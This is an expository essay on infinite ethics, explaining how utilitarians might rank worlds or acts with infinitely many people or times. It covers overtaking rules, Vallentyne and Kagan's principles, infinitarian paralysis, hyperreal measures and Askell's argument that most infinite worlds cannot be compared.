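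The population does not have to explode if the strength of people's feelings grows without limit instead. In *Infinite utility*, Jonsson (2021) gives a version in which one person arrives in each period and lives for two periods. The first person has utilities of −2 and then 4, the second −8 and 16, the third −32 and 64, and so on. Every life is worth living, but the totals for successive periods are −2, −4, −16, −64, ..., because each newcomer's suffering exceeds the previous person's pleasure in the same period.

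Cases like these do seem to require some kind of unlimited growth. If there were fixed limits on how many people are alive at once, how long they live and how much they feel, unfinished lives could hold only a limited amount of utility at any time. If one act made every life better than the other did by at least some fixed amount, its lead from completed lives would eventually exceed any difference that unfinished lives could make. The overtaking rule would then agree with a comparison of lives. So Cain's cases show that the rule can't be the whole of what utilitarians care about, but they don't show that it goes wrong in a steady world, which is what most people imagine when they think of endless generations.

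Cain holds that if one act is better for each individual, it is the better act. He would apply Vallentyne's overtaking rule only in some of the cases that comparing individuals does not settle. Suppose the people around the sphere are mortals who live for eighty years, with infinitely many alive at every moment. Whether the suffering is inside or outside the sphere, infinitely many people have good lives and infinitely many have bad ones. Here it does seem better, at least at first glance, to confine the suffering to the sphere.

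Comparing individuals works only if the same people exist whatever we do. The couple deciding when to have a child would change who exists, perhaps for all later generations. Jonsson therefore proposes comparing whole lives by birth date, matching the first person born in one future with the first person born in the other, whoever they are. This gives the right answer about the two-period lives and also works when the futures contain different people. But if we also add up the lives in order of birth, the objection about rearrangement applies again.

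Relativity causes a further difficulty, because observers moving relative to each other can disagree about whether two distant events happen at the same time. Cain describes an endless series of good events worth 1 unit each and an endless series of bad events worth −1 each, except that the first bad event is worth only −1/2. For one observer, the first good event coincides with the first bad one, the second with the second, and so on, so the running total is always 1/2. For another observer, the first bad event happens alone, and each good event then coincides with the next bad one, so the total is always −1/2. Bringing about both series is therefore better than preventing them for the first observer and worse for the second. Cain suggests that the rule might apply only when all observers would get the same result, which would leave more pairs of acts unranked.

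### Vallentyne's reply

Vallentyne replied to Van Liedekerke and Cain in the 1995 issue of the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* that carried their papers, and granted that each was right about an important point. He agreed with Cain on the choice between people and times, writing, in a line Jonsson quotes, that "the spirit of traditional utilitarianism goes with the person-centered approach". This was a large concession, because he had defended the overtaking rule as the best way to preserve that spirit. But he denied that the objections made the rule's core idea less plausible than the standard practice of comparing totals.

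He seems right about that. Comparing totals respects anonymity in the hotel, where both totals are infinite, but only by treating 2 units a day forever as no better than 1. It also does not avoid Cain's problem. In the world where the headache comes later, the total is positive infinity if we add up months and negative infinity if we add up lives, so anyone who relies on totals also has to decide whether people or times matter. If people matter, Vallentyne's rule needs more than a small repair, because a running total requires an order, and people, unlike days, do not come in any order that a utilitarian has reason to care about.

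## What did Vallentyne, Kagan and Bostrom make of the problem?

In 1997 Vallentyne and the moral philosopher Shelly Kagan published "Infinite Value and Finitely Additive Value Theory", which shows how much a utilitarian can compare without the order that a running total needs. Vallentyne later described the paper in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy as an abstract generalization of his 1993 idea. It ranks whole worlds instead of acts, and the good in those worlds may belong to people, times, places or any other location.

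Vallentyne and Kagan start from a principle they call the Basic Idea. If two worlds have the same locations, and one is better relative to every finite set of them, then it is better overall. The locations could be the days of one immortal person or the lives of infinitely many mortals. Suppose every location has 2 units of goodness in one world and 1 in the other. Any ten locations then have 20 units in the first world and 10 in the second. The first world has twice as much in every other finite set too, so it is better overall. Since a single location is also a finite set, the Basic Idea, like the weak Pareto principle, applies only where one world is better at every location.

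One exception is therefore enough to block it. For example, the world 2, 2, 2, 2, ... is ahead of the world 1, 3, 1, 1, ... everywhere except the second location. Under Vallentyne and Kagan's first strengthening, the first world is better if, whatever finite set of locations we start from, we can add finitely many more so that its total is ahead and stays ahead no matter what else we add. Starting from the second location alone, the totals are 2 and 3. With any other location added they are 4 and 4, with a third they are 6 and 5, and every further location adds one unit to the lead. The order in which we add the locations doesn't matter.

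The full version also requires the lead to stay above some fixed amount. Unlike the 1993 overtaking rule, it therefore does not count a lead that shrinks towards zero.

The first strengthening cannot rank 3, 2, 3, 2, ... against 4, 0, 4, 0, .... If we keep adding odd-numbered locations, the second world's total becomes higher, and if we keep adding even-numbered ones, the first's does. But if the locations are days, we can restrict the comparison to unbroken stretches of time. Any four consecutive days hold 10 units in the first world and 8 in the second, and the first world also has more over every longer stretch. Vallentyne and Kagan's second strengthening therefore ranks it higher. This works even for someone who has always existed, for whom a running total would already be infinite on any given day. It requires locations with a natural order, which Vallentyne and Kagan think times and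 places arguably have and people do not.

### Infinite soccer

Hamkins and Montero (2000), in *With infinite utility, more needn't be better*, rejected even the Basic Idea. They imagined a soccer team with infinitely many players, whose talent levels are ..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, ..., and a trainer who raises every player by one unit. The team has one player at each level both before and after the training. Hamkins and Montero concluded that the training does not make the team better, because a world and its exact structural copy are equally good, a principle they called Isomorphism.

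Isomorphism implies anonymity when the locations have no order, but it is weaker when they are ordered, because a copy must then preserve the order. If the order of the rooms in Bostrom's hotel counts, the two arrangements of guests are not copies of each other, because two rooms in three have happy guests in one arrangement and only one in three in the other. In a companion paper, *Utilitarianism in Infinite Worlds* (2000), Hamkins and Montero also argued that one of the most inclusive ranking principles then available contradicts the idea that adding utility makes a world better.

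Lauwers and Vallentyne replied in 2004 by asking whether the good belongs to the players or to the positions on the field. If every player improves by one unit and then takes over the position of the teammate who used to be one unit better, each position is filled exactly as before, and they agree that the team is no better. They disagree with Hamkins and Montero about a team in which the talent at every position goes up. Their argument starts with a team of beginners:

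1. Every position has talent 0. A trainer raises one position to 1. The totals are 0 and 1, so the team is better.
2. The trainer then raises every other position to 1. No position is worse than before, so the team is at least as good as it was after step 1.
3. A team with 1 everywhere is therefore better than a team with 0 everywhere.
4. Adding the same amounts to both teams, position by position, should not change which is better. Add ..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, ... to each, and the result is Hamkins and Montero's team after and before its training.

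Hamkins and Montero accept the principles behind the first two steps, so they must reject the fourth. Lauwers and Vallentyne admit that this position is consistent. But in finite cases a utilitarian needs only the differences between two outcomes, and it is hard to see why the amounts shared by both should start to matter when there are infinitely many locations.

The soccer case also needs infinitely many levels of talent. If there were only ten, some player would be at the lowest level on the team. Once every position improved, nobody would be left at that level, so the new team could not be a copy of the old one. Economists are still working out which sets of levels allow anonymity and Pareto principles to coexist. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) studies the requirement that a future is better if no period is worse and all but finitely many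 are better. Combining this requirement with anonymity in a single numerical measure requires the same restrictions on the levels as combining the weak Pareto principle with anonymity.

Lauwers and Vallentyne derive a simple rule from their argument. Take two worlds with the same locations, and add up the gains and the losses in moving from the first to the second separately. If at least one of these sums is finite, the second world is better when the gains are larger and worse when the losses are larger. If both are infinite, the rule doesn't rank the worlds. They prove that the rule's condition for one world being better is equivalent to Vallentyne and Kagan's first strengthening, and it is much easier to use. The rule also covers worlds that are equally good. For example, moving from 1, 1, 1, 1, ... to 0, 3/2, 5/4, 9/8, ... brings a loss of 1 and gains of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, so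 the two worlds are equally good although both totals are infinite.

In *Transcending the infinite utility debate*, Tim Mulgan (2002) accepts that an infinite future threatens to paralyse utilitarianism. He examines Vallentyne and Kagan's proposal but concludes that utilitarians would do best to bypass the debate. Bypassing it would be easier if they could be sure that the infinite case never arises.

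### Finite acts in an infinite world

Nelson had considered acts whose effects go on forever. In 2011, Bostrom argued that the problem arises even if each act makes only a finite difference, because the world may already be infinite. Cosmologists have evidence that space may be infinite. If it contains infinitely many planets, then with probability one it contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy people. On the standard way of adding up value, the value of such a world is infinity minus infinity, and no finite change alters that. Ending world hunger is then no better than causing a famine. Bostrom calls this result infinitarian paralysis.

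Garcia and Nelson had noted in *The Problem of Endless Joy* that a utilitarian who ranks whole worlds would face such a problem if human history never ended. In Bostrom's version, the problem would remain even if human history ended, since there would still be infinitely many people elsewhere. It would also remain for a utilitarian who believes that the world is finite but gives even a small probability to an infinite world of this kind, because every act would then have an undefined expected value.

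Counting only an act's effects seems to solve this. Suppose an endless line of people have well-being 1, −1, 1, −1, ..., and you can give one of them an extra unit. The effect is worth 1, whatever the rest of the line adds up to. Bostrom objects that you would then have a duty to do good that does not make the world better. His more damaging objection is that an act's effects might themselves be infinite. Current physics suggests that we can affect only finitely many people, since no influence travels faster than light, but it may be wrong. If there is any chance that an act would change infinitely many lives by at least some fixed amount, the expected value of its effects may be undefined too. Nelson's problem then returns, even for someone who thinks endless effects very unlikely.

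Bostrom's first objection no longer holds if we compare worlds by gains and losses. Giving one person an extra unit brings a gain of 1 and no loss, so it makes the world better. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, find that almost every proposal for extending utilitarianism to infinite worlds has this consequence. Most people working on the problem therefore accept an answer to paralysis in its original form, which concerns a finite act in an infinite world.

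### Order, gaps and risk

Bostrom nevertheless finds three faults in the ranking rules. One is that the second strengthening relies on order in space and time, so the hotel can become better just because its guests swap rooms. A utilitarian who cannot accept that can use the first strengthening instead, but then cannot compare 3, 2, 3, 2, ... with 4, 0, 4, 0, ...

The rules also leave some pairs of worlds unranked. Bostrom imagines a world with one endless series of places followed by a second endless series, which has a last place but no first. Each place holds 2 units in the first series and 1 in the second. In a rival world every place holds 1, except for a single place in the second series that holds 2. The original world is better at infinitely many places and worse at only one, but the second strengthening doesn't rank the two, because no bounded region around that one place reaches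 the first series. Lauwers and Vallentyne's rule does rank them, since the gains are infinite and the loss is 1, so the example is less damaging than it looks. A harder case is 0, 0, 0, ... against 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1, ..., where the gains and losses are both infinite and the second world's running total repeats 1, −1, 0 forever.

Finally, a ranking does not show how much better one world is than another. Suppose you can have 2 units a day forever, or toss a coin for either 1 unit a day forever or some larger daily amount. If the larger amount is 100, you should probably toss the coin, and if it is 2.1, you should not. The three outcomes rank in the same order in both cases, so you can't decide from the ranking alone.

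Meacham, in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, answers this by working out expected values at each location before comparing acts. For example, infinitely many babies each have candy worth 2 units, and you can gamble with all of it. Each baby has a one in three chance of ending up with 3 units and a two in three chance of ending up with 1, with the same outcome for all of them. The expected amount is 5/3 per baby, so gambling leaves every baby 1/3 of a unit worse off in expectation. Gambling is therefore wrong, and we can conclude this without measuring the value of a whole world.

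Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, explore another difficulty about risk, a conflict between two attractive principles: that what is better for everyone is better overall, and that what is sure to turn out better is better on balance. They find that the conflict affects many theories besides utilitarianism. Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution over the value of humanity's future that has no expected value. This can happen even if every possible future has a finite total, because the totals may have no upper limit. A utilitarian who relied on expected value alone could then accept Nelson's prediction that pleasure and pain will end and still be unable to rank any two acts.

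### Hyperreal numbers

In his 1992 letter to Garcia and Nelson, Sobel suggested measuring infinite utility with hyperreal numbers, which Abraham Robinson used in the 1960s to give calculus a new foundation. They include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities that obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so adding 1 to an infinite hyperreal gives a larger one. Nelson's argument requires all infinite totals to be the same size, and a utilitarian who used hyperreals could deny that they are. Garcia and Nelson mentioned the idea in *The Problem of Endless Joy* but did not claim to have grasped its details.

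Bostrom worked out a version that uses hyperreals. A hyperreal can be written as an endless sequence of ordinary numbers, and two sequences that differ in only finitely many places stand for the same hyperreal. Bostrom therefore lists the running totals of good across locations. If he listed the good at each location instead, 1, 3, 1, 1, ... would have the same value as 1, 1, 1, 1, ... With running totals, the extra 2 units show up in every place from the second on. The running totals of 1, 1, 1, 1, ... are 1, 2, 3, 4, ..., which stands for an infinite number called ω.

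| World | Running totals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, ... | 1, 2, 3, 4, ... | ω |
| 1, 3, 1, 1, ... | 1, 4, 5, 6, ... | ω + 2 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, ... | 2, 4, 6, 8, ... | 2ω |

These values can be combined with probabilities. Suppose one act certainly leads to a world worth ω + 2, while another has probability *p* of leading to a world worth ω and otherwise leads to one worth ω + 3. The second act has an expected value of ω + 3(1 − *p*), so it is better if and only if *p* is less than 1/3.

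The problem arises when neither sequence stays ahead. To compare any two hyperreals, we need to decide which infinite sets of places count as "almost all" of them. A consistent set of such decisions is called an ultrafilter, and mathematicians can choose among many. Compare a world whose running totals are 1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0, ... with a world of zeros. If places 1, 4, 7, ... count as almost all, the first world is better. If places 2, 5, 8, ... do, it is worse, and if places 3, 6, 9, ... do, the two are equal. The choice of ultrafilter makes no difference to a mathematician's theorems, but here it would determine which world is better, and there is no moral reason to choose one over another.

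Ord revived the approach in 2025 and suggests accepting only those rankings that hold on every ultrafilter. This removes the arbitrariness, but it ranks endless futures exactly as the overtaking rule does. Hyperreals add a measure of how much better one future is than another. The theory still depends on order, since Ord sees no way to apply the method to an unordered collection of people, and applying it to people spread through space requires choosing a central point to count from.

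### Should the couple wait a year?

The case of the couple deciding whether to have a child this year or next shows how much of Nelson's problem these rules solve. Suppose either child would begin an endless line of descendants, one in each generation. Every life would be worth 50 units, except that the mother's illness would reduce the value of the life of a child born this year to 30. Waiting seems clearly better. But Vallentyne and Kagan's principles, as given above, apply only to worlds with the same locations, and these two futures contain different people.

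An obvious extension is to count anyone who does not exist in a world as having 0 there. Meacham does this, and so do Tarsney and Wilkinson. Waiting then brings gains of 50 + 50 + 50 + ... and losses of 30 + 50 + 50 + ... Both sums are infinite, so comparing them gives no verdict. It would give none even if every life in the later line were worth 60. On Meacham's view, an act is wrong only if the differences count against it in whatever order we add them, so the couple may either wait or not. For this choice, his view is as permissive as Nelson's argument suggested utilitarianism might be.

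Counting absent people as 0 also makes the comparison depend on where zero falls on the well-being scale. Meacham compares a world in which one person has 3 units with a world in which that person and another have 1 each. The first is better, by 3 to 2. If the scale gave each existing person ten more units, the totals would be 13 and 22, and the second would be better. The couple would need to know what level of well-being makes a life neither good nor bad.

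Askell (2018) argues in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* that a cleverer rule for comparing people may not help. To illustrate the argument, suppose two futures, Early and Late, have no people in common, and each contains infinitely many lives worth 1 and infinitely many worth 0. Suppose also that Early is at least as good as Late.

1. Imagine copies of both futures in which the two populations have changed places. Only the identities of the people differ, so the copy of Early must be at least as good as the copy of Late.
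2. The copy of Late contains the people of Early. We can assign its lives so that everyone who had 1 still has 1, and every second person who had 0 now has 1. By the strong Pareto principle, the copy of Late is better than Early.
3. The copy of Early contains the people of Late. We can assign its lives so that nobody gains and every second person who had 1 now has 0. Late is therefore better than the copy of Early.
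4. Early is thus at least as good as Late, which is better than the copy of Early, which is at least as good as the copy of Late, which is better than Early. Early would have to be better than itself.

The same reasoning rules out Late being at least as good as Early, so neither is better and they are not equal. Askell concludes that most infinite worlds cannot be compared. Her most questionable assumption here is that the two populations could swap places. The couple's example depends on a child conceived at another time being a different person. Someone who believes this because they think origins are essential to identity may deny that the later people could have lived the earlier lives. Askell defends the possibility of a swap, and even without it the people-based rules would give the couple no answer.

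The couple's options are easier to compare if the good belongs to times and places instead of people. With the numbers above, the two futures match in every generation but the first, so waiting stays 20 units ahead forever. Real histories would not match so neatly. If a coin toss decided which future was one unit better in each generation, each would overtake the other infinitely often, and the overtaking rule would rank neither higher.

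But the couple can't foresee those swings. Tarsney and Wilkinson take this uncertainty into account by comparing the probabilities of each amount of good at each location. If the couple have no reason to expect more good at any distant time and place from one choice than from the other, the distant future cancels out and the choice depends on the child's suffering. This doesn't work if the locations are people, because each choice makes possible an endless line of people whom the other rules out.

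If we compare worlds by times and places, a world can come out better even though it is worse for everyone in it, as Cain's expanding sphere showed. Comparing worlds person by person raises a different problem. Nebel (2026), in *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality*, argues that when there are infinitely many people, a rational agent whose only aim is the good of each person cannot be impartial and has to give some people more weight than others.

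Even with times and places, the method works only if the foreseeable effects are finite or all favor the same act. Suppose the couple knew that waiting would benefit every later generation in one country and harm every later generation in another. The expected gains and losses would both be infinite. Tarsney and Wilkinson consider such cases improbable but possible, and regard them as unsolved.
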